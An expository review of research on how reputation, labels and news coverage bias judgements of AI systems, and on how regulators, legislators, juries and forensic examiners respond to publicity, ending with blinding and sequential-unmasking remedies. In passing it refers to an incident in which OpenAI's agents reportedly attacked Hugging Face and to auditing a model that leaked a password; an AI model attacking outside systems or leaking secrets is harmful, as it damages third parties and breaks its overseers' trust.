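Suppose an answer deserves 6 out of 10, the evaluator expected a 9, and the rating shifts by *k* times that 3-point gap. If *k* is 0.3, the expectation raises the rating to 6.9, while if *k* is −0.3, disappointment lowers it to 5.1. A good reputation therefore helps a system only if its work is good enough, or hard enough to judge, to avoid disappointing people.

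Expectations might also change the results an evaluator gets from the system. A tester who believes that a model can find security flaws may spend an hour refining requests, while a sceptical tester gives up after five minutes. If the first tester finds more flaws, performance has changed, and the count of flaws is accurate even though it partly measures the tester's persistence. But if both testers get the same results and one is more impressed, only the rating has changed. Researchers have to measure both performance and ratings to distinguish these cases.

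### An AI that did not exist

A placebo is a sham treatment, such as a sugar pill, that can make patients feel better because they expect it to. Kosch and colleagues applied the idea to AI by telling people about a system that did not exist.

In their first experiment, Kosch and colleagues gave 255 people the same 20 word puzzles in random order, without help. They told one group that it would get no assistance, and a second that the puzzles would get easier after wrong answers and harder after right ones. They told the third that an AI would use a webcam to read stress from their heart rate and facial expressions, then adjust the difficulty. The second group expected to do better than the group told it would get no assistance, and still rated its own performance higher after finishing. The webcam story had no reliable effect on either rating. The three groups solved 71%, 71% and 68% of the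 puzzles, and the differences were not statistically significant.

The difficulty of the puzzles did not follow the second group's mistakes, and participants could have noticed this. Yet their agreement that the puzzles had adapted well was 4.30 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.54 in the group without assistance. Kosch and colleagues suggest that the cause was confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An easy puzzle straight after a mistake would have seemed to prove that the system worked, and participants may have paid less attention when this did not happen.

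In the second experiment, 75 people attempted 40 puzzles with the webcam AI supposedly on and 40 with it off. They expected to solve 24.4 with it and 21.1 without it. They solved about 24 either way, so their average prediction was accurate for the sham AI and too low for working alone. After doing the puzzles, they rated their own performance lower than they had before, but they still rated it higher for the half with the supposed AI.

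People who expected more help from the AI also tended to do better with it (a correlation of 0.28). Kosch and colleagues treat this as partial support for an effect on performance, but they did not randomly assign these individual differences in expectation. For example, people who did the AI half second had already practised, which might have raised both their expectations and their scores.

These experiments were published before ChatGPT came out, and their participants had probably used far less AI than today's evaluators. The participants also rated their own performance, while paid raters judge the system's answers.

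### A later test with a computer mouse

Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, tested the same idea on 28 students, who each did three rounds of clicking on targets with an ordinary mouse. In one round, the researchers said that predictive AI was correcting the cursor. In another, they attached a fake sensor to the student's left hand and said that AI was using its signals. The order of the rounds varied.

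| Average result | No AI claimed | "Predictive AI" | "Biosensor AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1 to 7) | 3.61 | 5.57 | 5.64 |
| Workload, rated afterwards (0 to 100) | 39.2 | 37.6 | 35.7 |
| Usability, rated afterwards (0 to 100) | 83.2 | 82.7 | 73.3 |
| Wrong clicks | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |

The descriptions raised expectations by about two points on a seven-point scale but did not reliably change anything else. The biosensor's lower usability score was statistically significant on one test but not on the test better suited to the data. The study was large enough to detect medium-sized effects but could easily have missed small ones.

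The task and the questions afterwards differed from those in the earlier experiments, so this was not an exact repeat. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that the students were too familiar with how a mouse feels for a description to change their ratings. If so, reputation should matter most for systems an evaluator has never used. In interviews, though, many students described the mouse with "predictive AI" as smoother or faster, and none suspected deception even when the researchers asked directly. An evaluator's written comments could therefore reflect a product's reputation even if the numerical ratings do not.

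### When a bad description has little effect

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, tested whether good descriptions of an AI system raise people's expectations and bad ones lower them. Participants had to identify letters that flashed on a screen. The researchers told about half of the 64 participants that an AI system had improved earlier users' performance and reduced their stress. They told the rest that it was "unreliable" and "risky", and that it had worsened performance and increased stress. Everyone then did the task with the AI supposedly on and with it supposedly off, though there was no AI in either case.

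Both groups believed that the AI helped. Their estimates from before and after the task averaged 142 of 200 letters right with it and 130 without it. The negative description did not reliably change this belief. Participants did perform slightly better with the AI supposedly on, by 7 milliseconds in speed and 0.7 percentage points in accuracy. Practice made a larger difference, with responses about 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the session than in the first.

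The bad description may still have had an effect. Participants who read it gave the system lower average ratings on all eight statements that Kloft and colleagues list, such as whether the system improved their performance, although only one difference was statistically reliable. With about 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect.

Kloft and colleagues then gave the negative description to 90 people online and required 46 of them to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. The other 44 were optimistic about the AI anyway. The 46 were only about half as optimistic about overall performance and speed, and did not expect to get more letters right with the AI than without it. Some bad publicity may therefore fail to lower expectations because readers do not take it in.

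Bad press may not always lower ratings. A general warning may have less effect than an example of a failure, such as the absurd chatbot answers that put parents off in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment. People can also think badly of AI in general and still expect a particular tool to help them. Kloft and colleagues excluded people with a computer science background from their laboratory study, and professional testers might take a report of poor results more seriously than the participants did.

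### How a placebo control works

Suppose people rate their satisfaction with an old writing assistant at 60 out of 100 and with its replacement at 72. The replacement might be better, or people might like it more because they have heard that it is. To find out, researchers can give a third group the old assistant but describe it as the new one. If this group's average is 66, then:

total difference (12) = effect of expectation (66 − 60) + real benefit (72 − 66)

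The third group is the placebo control. Kosch and colleagues distinguish this design from studies like those above, which compare a sham only with no treatment. Such studies can show whether expectations matter, but not how much a working system helps. Kosch and colleagues searched research on human-computer interaction and found 27 papers on placebo effects, only four of which used a placebo control.

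Subtracting a sham system's ratings from the real system's ratings removes the effect of expectations only if people expect as much from the sham as from the real system. This is harder to arrange with software than with pills, because software users can often tell which version they have. In Kloft and colleagues' laboratory study, 10 of the 64 participants said afterwards that they had not believed in the AI, and another 27 had been somewhat suspicious. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking people beforehand what they expect and checking that the groups match.

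### Real models under the wrong name

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, varied both the model and its description. They gave each of 162 American online workers one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Each person first saw a page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. For a third of participants, the page described the model they would use. Another third read about a better model from the same family, so someone using GPT-3.5 might read about GPT-5. The rest read about a weaker one. Participants then used their assigned model to recreate an image, write a job application message and invent funny phrases to fit sets of letters.

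Before starting, people with an oversold model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those with an undersold one (*d* = 0.66). After the three tasks, people still rated the oversold models higher, but by a smaller margin. Most people in the oversold group had one of the weakest models and most in the undersold group had one of the strongest, so accurate raters should have rated the undersold models higher by then. The remaining gap suggests that the description still affected ratings, but the main analysis does not test whether that gap could be due to chance.

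The description did not reliably change the quality of the finished work, which depended on the real model. An AI judge scored the work and agreed modestly with human raters, though about as well as they agreed with each other. The description did seem to change how people worked. In the last task, people with an oversold model sent more and shorter messages and submitted phrases closer to the model's own wording. A tester who copies a famous model's suggestions may therefore be running a different test from one who argues with an obscure model's suggestions, even if the scores in this experiment came out the same.

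Morabito and colleagues conclude that users' ratings reflect how a model is presented to them, not the quality of its work. Changes in people's opinions correlated with whether the model had met their expectations, but not with the quality of the finished work. This correlation is weaker evidence than the comparison between descriptions, because participants were not randomly assigned to be disappointed, and saying that a model fell short is already close to rating it lower.

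News can also affect what people believe about a chatbot's motives. In 2023, Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and Maes reported in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* that giving people such beliefs beforehand can make an AI seem more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. These are perceptions, so the result does not mean the AI gave better answers. Morabito and colleagues cite this experiment, but their study does not replicate it because they varied beliefs about the AI's ability, not its motives.

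In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) offered British participants two models, one with five stars for performance and one with three. Both secretly ran on GPT-4o mini. Among the 173 people who also saw energy labels, 68 chose the three-star model, which had the better energy label. They later reported lower satisfaction (a median of 5.33, compared with 6.00) and lower quality (5.00, compared with 5.33). Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, but the participants chose their own model, and people who pick an efficient model may also be harder to please.

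### Human and AI labels

Other experiments keep the text the same and change only what readers know about its author. Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues (2025), in *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI*, used 25 popular questions from Quora and Stack Overflow. Each of 846 online participants saw five of these questions, picked at random, and chose between a person's answer and an AI model's. About half of the participants could see which was which. The study was an online survey, though the researchers call it a field experiment.

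People chose the AI's answer 71% of the time without labels and 67% of the time with them, which is still a strong preference. If every choice were independent, the drop would plausibly be between about 0.6 and 6.5 percentage points. The true uncertainty is probably greater because most people made several choices. Parshakov and colleagues grouped their data by gender instead of by person when they calculated the uncertainty, so their significance tests aren't reliable either.

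The effect was larger in *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026), an experiment on literary style. The French writer Raymond Queneau told the same trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. Haverals and Martin took 30 of these in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own versions. They asked 556 people which text in each pair better matched a given style, such as a sonnet or a Cockney voice. People chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with swapped labels. Changing the stated author therefore shifted choices by 13.7 percentage points.

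The labels named Queneau as well as GPT-4, so some participants may have been deferring to a celebrated author rather than to human writers in general. Haverals and Martin tested neutral labels only on AI judges, so it remains unclear whether this explains people's choices. Because participants chose between two texts, the results also don't show whether they raised their opinion of the "human" text or lowered their opinion of the "AI" one. Parshakov and colleagues cite earlier research in which naming a human expert improved ratings, while revealing that AI was involved made little difference.

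Relying on a label that says who wrote a text is sometimes reasonable. Most readers can't check an answer about how antidepressants work, so the author's identity is useful evidence for them. Relying on the label is harder to justify in the style experiment, where participants could see both texts and only had to say which fitted the style better.

### The missing test of developers' names

Few experiments show human raters the names of particular models, and even fewer compare rival developers. Morabito and colleagues came closest, but they showed participants the names together with capability scores, compared only models within one family, and did not measure what participants already thought of each model. Klesel and Messer gave both of their models the same invented name to keep opinions about brands out of the results. We therefore can't tell from these studies how much a rater who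 has read about OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face would mark down an answer labeled as OpenAI's.

To measure how much a developer's damaged reputation lowers ratings of its AI system's work, researchers could take a set of answers and attach one of two developers' names to each at random. Half of the raters would first read about an incident at the first developer. Suppose the story lowered scores by 6 points for answers with that developer's name and by 1 point for answers with its rival's. The 1-point drop would reflect greater strictness towards AI in general, or distrust spreading to the rival, and the other 5 points would be the effect of the first developer's damaged reputation. If the answers included both arithmetic problems and open-ended advice, researchers could also test whether that effect disappears when raters can check the work.

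## How coverage affects regulators, legislators and courts

Officials have more power over an AI system than most other evaluators do, since a regulator can order it off the market and a court can make its developer pay damages. Researchers have measured how news affects officials in their real work, which they have rarely done for raters and auditors, but most of the decisions they studied concerned medicines or crimes. The results are easy to misread because coverage can change an official decision in four ways, only one of which is a bias in assessment.

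### Four routes from a story to a decision

If a newspaper reports that an AI tutoring app has given children dangerous advice about dieting, the article may affect the regulator in four ways. It may provide new evidence, for instance by printing conversations that nobody had sent to the regulator. It may lead the regulator to consider the app ahead of 40 older complaints. It may prompt parents and ministers to ask every day why the app is still on sale, so that the regulator decides in three weeks instead of three months. It may also change an official's judgement, so that a borderline conversation they would have called harmless in a quiet month now seems dangerous to them.

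Only the last route involves misjudging the app, but the others can also do damage. Suppose 30% of all tutoring apps break the rules, and the regulator investigates 20 apps that were in the news and 2 that were not. It will find about six offenders in the first group and probably one or none in the second. Every finding may be correct, but anyone who reads the list of offenders will think the press picked out the worst apps.

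Official documents occasionally show how a story influenced an agency. NHTSA's form on Waymo's driverless taxis listed media reports as the prompt for its investigation, so coverage put the case on the agenda, although the later recall no longer depended on the original story. The form does not show whether NHTSA was responding to the publicity or to the facts reported. The agency might have opened the same investigation if a bus driver had emailed it the same account.

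The Federal Trade Commission's 2026 probe of Anthropic and OpenAI is even harder to interpret. OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face and newspapers had covered it, so officials could have learnt of it either way, and the probe doesn't show whether the disclosure or the coverage mattered. To find out, researchers would have to compare incidents that were similarly severe and disclosed in similar detail, but only some of which received heavy coverage.

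### Stories sent to state legislators

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, describe a preregistered field experiment on what attracts legislators' attention. In late 2021, they and an AI think tank sent each of more than 7,300 US state legislative offices one of six emails, chosen at random, with an invitation to a webinar. Some emails told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others offered expert information and a fact sheet, and the control emails only gave background on the think tank. Each kind had two versions, one about technological competition and one about ethics.

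Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked through to further material, or registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and narratives raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 10% of the control offices had engaged, the other two figures would be 12.8% and 13.4%. Schiff and Schiff give 30% for narratives in their summary for a London School of Economics blog, but on either figure narratives did about as well as expert information.

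The result surprised the researchers, because people who work on AI policy emphasize technical expertise so heavily. They also found that emails about ethics engaged offices as much as emails about economic competition did. Offices in states that had not yet passed laws on AI responded more, as did those in legislatures with more staff and resources.

The experiment measured engagement rather than agreement, so a legislator who opened the Williams story to prepare a speech against regulation counted the same as one whom it had persuaded. In many offices, an assistant may have clicked the link. The control emails linked to the think tank's website, which may have looked duller than a story or a fact sheet. The experiment shows that a story can get a busy office to open material about AI, but not that legislators who read the story give it more weight than it deserves. It also tested emails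 from a think tank, so the results may not apply to newspaper articles.

### Public discussion and Congress

Without an experiment, it is hard to tell whether legislators are responding to the public and the press or influencing them. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared three weekly series from 2017 to 2019: about 4.9 million public Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence. Schiff used keyword lists to identify which of them discussed innovation, ethics or international competition.

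The table shows how much more Congress posted about each subject than usual in weeks when public messages or newspaper articles on it rose by one standard deviation.

| Subject | Rise in public messages | Rise in *New York Times* articles |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | +22.4% | +13.1% |
| Innovation | +20.2% | +18.0% |
| Ethics | +13.1% (not significant) | +13.6% (not significant) |
| Competition | +3.7% (not significant) | +3.7% (not significant) |

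The percentages look large because members of Congress sent so few messages about AI. Together they averaged fewer than seven a week, so an increase of 22.4% is about one and a half extra messages a week. Sending more messages about AI also doesn't necessarily mean that members will vote differently.

Comparing activity within the same week cannot show who acted first, and a product launch or a scandal could have drawn everyone's attention at once. Schiff therefore also used vector autoregression, which predicts each series from the previous two weeks of all three. Public discussion still predicted what Congress posted and accounted for 9% to 10% of the variation in its attention to AI, while Congress did not noticeably influence the public. The newspaper's influence on Congress was uncertain under this method. Schiff warns against treating either set of results as firm evidence of causation.

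Schiff had expected that the public might have special influence when it raised ethical concerns, and reasonably concludes that it did not. But the table does not show that ethical concerns had no influence. The estimates for ethics are positive but imprecise, and the fact that only the innovation result is statistically significant does not establish that the two differ.

The share of Congress's AI messages that mentioned ethics rose from almost nothing to about half over the three years, while the public's share rose only from 5% or 6% to 8%. The newspaper's share rose from about 70% to more than 90%. Legislators may have picked up the subject from the press, campaigners or academics, and the campaigners or academics may also have influenced the newspaper. This was before ChatGPT, when AI was a minor subject in Congress, so the size of these relationships is a poor guide to their size in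 2026.

### Waiting costs at the drug regulator

Carpenter (2002), in *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval*, studied 450 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed between 1977 and 2000. The more coverage a disease received, the faster the FDA tended to review drugs for it. Carpenter's explanation is that coverage makes delay more damaging to the agency.

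A later and more general model, which Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, applies to drugs, licences, permits and grants, treats approval as an optimal stopping problem. The regulator learns more about a product the longer it reviews it, and has to decide when to stop learning and approve. In simplified form, it should approve when:

value of another month of review = cost of another month of waiting

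The value of further review usually falls with time, because the early months reveal the most obvious dangers. Suppose another month of review avoids 4 units of harm at the start, and that this value halves every six months, to 2 after six months and 1 after twelve. If the regulator counts each month of waiting as 1 unit of harm, it should approve the drug after a year. If pressure from newspapers and patients' groups makes it give delay twice as much weight, it will approve after six months. It approves earlier because it has accepted more uncertainty about the drug, not because it has formed a better opinion of it.

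Approving the drug after six months is right if the coverage drew attention to suffering that the regulator had overlooked. Patients then gain 12 units from getting the drug sooner and lose about 9 from the six months of review that the regulator gives up. If the coverage only embarrassed the agency, patients gain 6 units and still lose about 9, so the earlier approval is a mistake.

The same reasoning applies to an AI regulator that has suspended a driverless taxi service and must decide when to let it resume. The regulator would have more to lose by waiting if news stories focused on elderly passengers stranded at home, and more to lose by approving too early if they focused on a fatal crash. In the second case, it might go on testing long after the tests had stopped revealing anything. Coverage could affect the decision in either direction even if the regulator's estimate of the crash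 rate was accurate throughout.

Carpenter's data cannot prove that coverage speeds up reviews, because coverage isn't assigned to diseases at random. Deadly diseases attract journalists, and the FDA has good reason to review treatments for them quickly regardless of coverage. Patients' groups lobby both reporters and regulators. Journalists may also write about a disease because a promising drug for it is close to approval, so the drug's progress causes the coverage. Researchers can adjust for factors they have measured, such as the number of deaths, but not for everything that makes a disease seem urgent.

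It is also risky to infer officials' motives from a pattern of fast and slow approvals. Carpenter argues in the 2004 paper that a regulator can appear to protect large firms without having been captured by them. Similarly, a regulator can approve drugs for well-publicised diseases more quickly without having given in to the press.

### French verdicts and the previous evening's news

French criminal courts offer a much cleaner test, which concerns the judgement itself. In the period studied, nine lay jurors and three professional judges tried the most serious crimes, such as murder, rape and armed robbery. They voted on guilt and then, if they convicted, on the sentence. Courts set trial dates months ahead, so it is largely chance whether the television news covers crime on the evening before a verdict.

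Philippe and Ouss (2017), in *No Hatred or Malice, Fear or Affection*, matched 16,342 convictions from 2004 to 2010 with the evening news on France's two main channels. Their preferred measure left out stories about trials or legislation, to avoid counting reports on the case itself. Sentences were 86 days longer when at least one crime story had appeared the evening before. The version in the *Journal of Political Economy* (Philippe and Ouss, 2018) gives the same figure of about three months.

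The average sentence was about ten years, so an average increase of 86 days is only 2.4%. But French courts normally give these sentences in whole years, so the increase could mean that one defendant in four received an extra year in prison.

Several checks suggest that the news caused the difference. Cases that ended after crime coverage were similar to other cases, and the number of crimes in the area did not explain the result. News on the day after the verdict, which could not have influenced it, had no significant effect. News about strikes, natural disasters and unemployment had no significant effect either, so the result was not simply due to jurors being in a bad mood. However, the difference between the day-before and day-after estimates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

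The effect faded quickly. News from two days before the verdict made no detectable difference, even when the trial had already begun. After one story, further stories on the same evening did not lengthen sentences any more. If jurors had been using the news to learn how common crime was, several stories should have had more effect than one, and the effect should still have been present two days later. Philippe and Ouss think that coverage instead made crime more prominent in jurors' minds, which is close to what Tversky and Kahneman meant by availability. Consistent with this, people in a national survey were more likely to say they felt unsafe in their neighbourhood the day after crime coverage, and this effect faded just as quickly.

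News could also make jurors more lenient. Each story about a miscarriage of justice was associated with sentences about 40 days shorter. At least three-quarters of these stories concerned one notorious case, in which courts had wrongly convicted a group of people of child abuse, so stories about less shocking errors might not have the same effect.

Coverage did not change whether jurors convicted. Philippe and Ouss had data on acquittals from only 25 of 95 counties, where courts acquitted fewer than 8% of defendants. Investigating judges had already dropped the weak cases, so there were few verdicts the news could have changed. Jurors also voted only once on guilt, and a conviction required a two-thirds majority. They voted on the sentence repeatedly until more than half agreed on a number, and any juror could move it up or down along the way. An AI auditor who checks whether a model leaked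 a password is like a juror voting on guilt in a strong case, while one who rates the leak's severity from 1 to 10 has the kind of freedom jurors had over the sentence.

### Do professional judges resist the news?

Philippe and Ouss found that sentences hardly varied with crime coverage in courts where professional judges decided alone. Those courts handle less serious offences, however, and their cases differ from murders and rapes in many other ways.

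Juvenile cases allow a closer comparison of courts with and without jurors. Defendants who were under 16 at the time of a serious crime are tried without jurors, while older juveniles are tried with them. Crime coverage lengthened sentences only in the courts with jurors. When the researchers narrowed the comparison to defendants aged 15 and 16, whose cases were most alike, the samples became small and the difference between the two kinds of court was not statistically significant.

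Experience is one possible reason for the pattern. Another is that a court of twelve people is more likely than a court of three to include somebody who watched the news. However, coverage had no effect in appeal courts, even though they had twelve jurors. The judges there were usually more experienced and may have steered the jurors better. The jurors also knew the original sentence, which gave them a starting point unrelated to the previous night's news.

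IPP's *The impact of the media on court rulings*, a policy brief on the French research, drops most of these qualifications. It presents courts of professional judges as unaffected and describes the news as having more influence when more people watch. In the paper, the difference between evenings with high and low audiences was not statistically significant. An official who read only the brief would be too confident that news coverage does not affect professional judges.

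Philippe and Ouss cite other research that gives more reason for doubt. Eren and Mocan (2016) found that juvenile sentences were 35 days (about 6%) longer after the judge's old university unexpectedly lost a football game. In experiments by Englich and colleagues, both legal professionals and lay people chose sentences 20% to 33% longer after seeing a high number than after seeing a low one. Judges may be good at ignoring the previous day's crime news, perhaps because they see crime every day, but still be swayed by other irrelevant influences. An AI auditor who reads incident reports all week might be similarly unmoved by one more, but nobody has tested this.

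### Publicity about the case itself

The French news was about other people's crimes, whereas pretrial publicity is news about the case itself that jurors see or hear before the trial. It can contain real evidence as well as rumour, but jurors must decide on what they hear in court, where the defence can challenge it.

Steblay and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis of earlier studies in 1999. *Are Lab Studies on PTP Generalizable?* (Daftary-Kapur and Penrod, 2014) summarises this research as showing that jurors who have seen negative publicity are more likely to find the defendant guilty than those who have seen less or none. Across such experiments, the correlation between seeing negative publicity and judging the defendant guilty averages about 0.32 before people hear the trial evidence and falls to about 0.16 afterwards.

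A correlation of 0.16 corresponds to a *d* of roughly 0.3. If half of the mock jurors had seen the publicity and half of all the jurors convicted, about 58% of those who had seen it would convict, compared with 42% of those who had not. Individual experiments vary so much around this average that it would not be surprising if the next one found no effect. *The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt*, a master's thesis at Purdue University that combined 98 results, found that publicity in the defendant's favour lowers perceptions of guilt. The size of the effect also depended on the type of crime, whether the case was real and the delay between the publicity and the verdict, among other things.

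The main objection to these experiments is that they leave too little time between the coverage and the trial. In Cal State Fullerton's *The Jury's Still Out on the Effects of Pretrial Publicity*, the communication researcher Jon Bruschke points out that real defendants often wait six months to two years for trial, while experimenters usually wait a few weeks at most. People forget a great deal in that time. Bruschke cites research in which participants read three front-page stories that named a drug dealer 17 times. Two weeks later, only one participant could remember the name.

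Bruschke's own studies of real trials also suggest a weaker effect. Among all US federal murder trials over three years, conviction rates were the same for cases with heavy publicity and cases with none, and highest for cases with a little. Defendants convicted by juries got longer sentences when their cases had more publicity. This fits the French finding that sentences vary with coverage but convictions do not, though notorious crimes may deserve longer sentences anyway. Article counts also don't show whether the coverage was hostile. Bruschke suggests that publicity can bring a defendant more resources, which could hide a bias against them.

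Jurors may forget a name but keep an impression, and a juror who no longer remembers where a claim came from may even think a witness said it. Daftary-Kapur and Penrod tried to make the conditions more realistic by recruiting 115 people in New York and 156 in Boston to follow a real trial online as it unfolded over ten weeks. The defendants were New York police officers charged with manslaughter over the shooting of Sean Bell. The New Yorkers had been able to follow the coverage since the shooting 14 months earlier. Few of the Bostonians knew of the case, so two weeks before the trial the researchers gave them five or ten articles slanted towards one side.

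| Participants | Convicted on at least one count: pro-prosecution group | Convicted on at least one count: pro-defence group |
|---|---|---|
| New York (groups by existing bias) | 72.4% | 40.6% |
| Boston (groups by assigned articles) | 62.8% | 40.0% |

The Boston result is more convincing because the researchers decided what people read. The 23-point gap persisted through ten weeks of testimony and repeated instructions to avoid the coverage. But the gap is between people who read articles with opposite slants, so the effect of hostile articles compared with no articles is probably smaller.

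The New York result is weaker evidence against Bruschke's argument than it seems. The researchers grouped the New Yorkers by the bias they already had, and distrust of the police could have led someone both to seek out critical articles and to favour conviction. New Yorkers could also keep reading about the case until the trial began, rather than going 14 months without coverage, so the study does not show how long an impression lasts without reminders.

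Taken with the French research, these results suggest that a story affects decisions for longer when it is closely related to the case. News about other crimes affected sentences for a day and left convictions unchanged, while articles about the defendants were still affecting mock jurors' verdicts weeks later. An auditor who has read about an attack by the model under review is therefore more at risk of bias than one who has read several gloomy articles about AI in general. Unlike a juror, though, the auditor can ask for more evidence and rerun the disputed test.

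### When officials ought to respond

Some of what these researchers measured may be officials doing their job. Voters elect legislators partly to take up their concerns, so a legislator who ignored a public outcry about facial recognition would be a poor representative. People harmed by a faulty benefits algorithm also know things about it that its designers do not. Schiff reviews these arguments and describes broad agreement among governments, companies and campaigners that the public should have a say in AI policy. Without public pressure, officials would hear mostly from industry and specialists, whose priorities are not neutral either. Coverage can also correct an official who has been giving too little weight to people's suffering, as in the drug example.

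This defence works less well for coverage than for public concern, because editors choose stories for many reasons and people who post about AI are not a representative sample of the population. Schiff suggests that the users in the study were more interested in innovation than in ethics because of who tends to discuss AI online. Officials can also make a show of listening to avoid doing anything more, which some critics call "participation-washing".

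How far the defence extends depends on the official's role. French jurors swear to disregard "hatred or malice or fear or affection", but legislators take no such oath. Elected judges fall between the two. Philippe and Ouss cite research by Lim and colleagues, which found that among judges chosen in non-partisan elections, a one-standard-deviation increase in newspaper coverage of the courts was associated with sentences 5.7 months (3.4%) longer for homicide, sexual assault and robbery. Voters might call this accountability, but a defendant could reasonably object to serving extra months because of local newspaper coverage.

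Public alarm may reasonably affect how much risk a regulator accepts, but it should not affect the regulator's estimate of how large the risk is. Suppose the evidence suggests that a driverless taxi service will have two serious crashes for every million miles. Public alarm is no reason to raise that estimate to three, but it may be a good reason to decide that two is too many, or to investigate this service before a less controversial one.

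Responsiveness to public opinion cannot justify the French sentences. Even if the public wanted harsher punishment for violent crime, it can hardly have wanted it only for defendants whose verdicts happened to follow a crime story on the evening news. An AI regulator would have the same problem if its severity ratings rose and fell with each week's headlines, even if every headline was true.

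## Keeping irrelevant information out of an evaluation

An evaluator who has read an alarming story about an AI system cannot choose to forget it. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, argues that awareness of a bias does not stop it, and that trying to suppress it can make it worse. Crime laboratories, medical researchers and employers have therefore tried to control what people know when they form a judgement. AI evaluators can do the same by hiding the names of the system and its developer (blinding), fixing the pass mark before anyone sees results, scoring separately before they talk, and releasing background information in stages.

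### Which information to withhold

*Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, a paper on forensic evidence, gives a formal test of relevance. Let E stand for what an examiner sees in two fingerprints, H for the hypothesis that the same finger left both, and A for the alternative that different fingers did. Context C is relevant to the comparison if it changes the probability of E under either hypothesis:

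p(E | H, C) ≠ p(E | H) or p(E | A, C) ≠ p(E | A)

A fingerprint examiner needs to know that a print came from a curved surface, because the curve may affect how the print looks. A suspect's confession is irrelevant to the comparison, because it does not change how the ridges would look, whether or not the suspect left the print. The confession does change how likely it was, before the comparison, that the suspect left the print, but that is for the jury to consider.

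Suppose a scorer has to decide whether a chatbot's answers reveal customers' addresses. A list of the real addresses is relevant because it lets the scorer tell a leaked address from an invented one. A news story about the developer's previous chatbot leaking addresses is irrelevant to the scorer's task, but it matters to whoever decides on release. If the scorer has also read the story and marks more harshly because of it, the story counts twice. If the decision-maker uses the story to set prior odds of 1 to 4 that the new chatbot has the same fault, and fair scoring gives a likelihood ratio of 3, the probability of the fault is about 43%. If harsher marking doubles the ratio, the decision-maker will arrive at 60%.

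### Fingerprints from a famous mistake

After the Madrid train bombing, examiners at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) wrongly matched a fingerprint from the scene to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) used this well-known error to test five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. The experts had agreed to be tested at some point within a year but did not know when.

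A colleague gave each of the five experts a pair of prints, said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched, and told them to ignore the background and consider only the prints. Each pair was actually one that the same expert had judged a definite match in a real case about five years earlier. Two other experts, who knew nothing about the study, had confirmed all five matches. This time, three of the five called the prints a definite non-match, one said there was too little information to decide, and only one stood by the original verdict.

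The study had no control group that re-examined the old prints without the story, so some experts might have changed their minds anyway. But *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which fingerprint experts who saw the same prints twice reached a different conclusion 10% of the time. At that rate, four or more of five experts would change their verdicts by chance only about once in 2,200 experiments. With only five participants, though, the share of experts such a story would sway could be anywhere from under half to nearly all.

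The context was also unusually strong because it effectively gave the experts the answer, which few headlines do. In earlier experiments by the same research group, emotional context influenced students' judgements of unclear prints but had little effect on clear ones.

Experiments with AI tools have found similar effects. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), participants compared a perpetrator's face with three possible matches. The researchers randomly assigned the faces criminal histories in one task and the software's confidence scores in another. Participants thought a face looked more like the perpetrator's when it was paired with a similar past crime or a high score. None of the three was the perpetrator, but 57% of participants picked one of them in the task with histories and 74% did in the task with scores.

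### Sequential unmasking

An examiner cannot compare a crime-scene print with a suspect's print without seeing both, even though seeing the suspect's print may influence how the examiner reads the other one. Sequential unmasking, which Krane and colleagues proposed for DNA evidence in 2008, deals with this by controlling the order. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, describe a stricter version:

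1. The examiner studies the crime-scene evidence alone and writes down what it shows.
2. The examiner records how confident they are in this analysis.
3. Only then does the examiner see the suspect's sample and compare the two.
4. The examiner may revise the first analysis within set limits, and logs every change.

The original procedure allowed unlimited changes as long as the examiner documented them. Dror and colleagues object that documenting changes makes bias easier to see but does not remove it. They suggest capping the number of changes, or letting examiners add to their first analysis but not delete from it. Another option is to allow changes to tentative judgements but require a blind review by a second examiner before anyone alters a confident one.

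Quigley-McBride and colleagues provide a worksheet for deciding what else an examiner should see, and when. It has 1-to-5 scales for each item's power to bias, subjectivity and irrelevance. They rate a colleague's verdict on the same evidence 4 for power to bias, 3 for subjectivity and 5 for irrelevance, which is a good reason to withhold it. A suspect's sample gets 4, 4 and 1, so the examiner needs it but should see it late. The researchers based these ratings on their reading of earlier experiments, so the numbers are not precise. Ideally, a case manager sorts the information before it reaches the examiner.

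They also recommend that whoever checks a verdict not know what it was. The experts who checked the Mayfield match did know, and research suggests that such checkers tend to agree with the first verdict. Suppose two AI auditors would each miss a particular fault 20% of the time. If they work independently, both miss it 4% of the time. If the second adopts the first one's verdict half the time and otherwise works independently, both miss it 12% of the time, and their agreement makes the result look better supported than it is.

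### Does working in stages improve accuracy?

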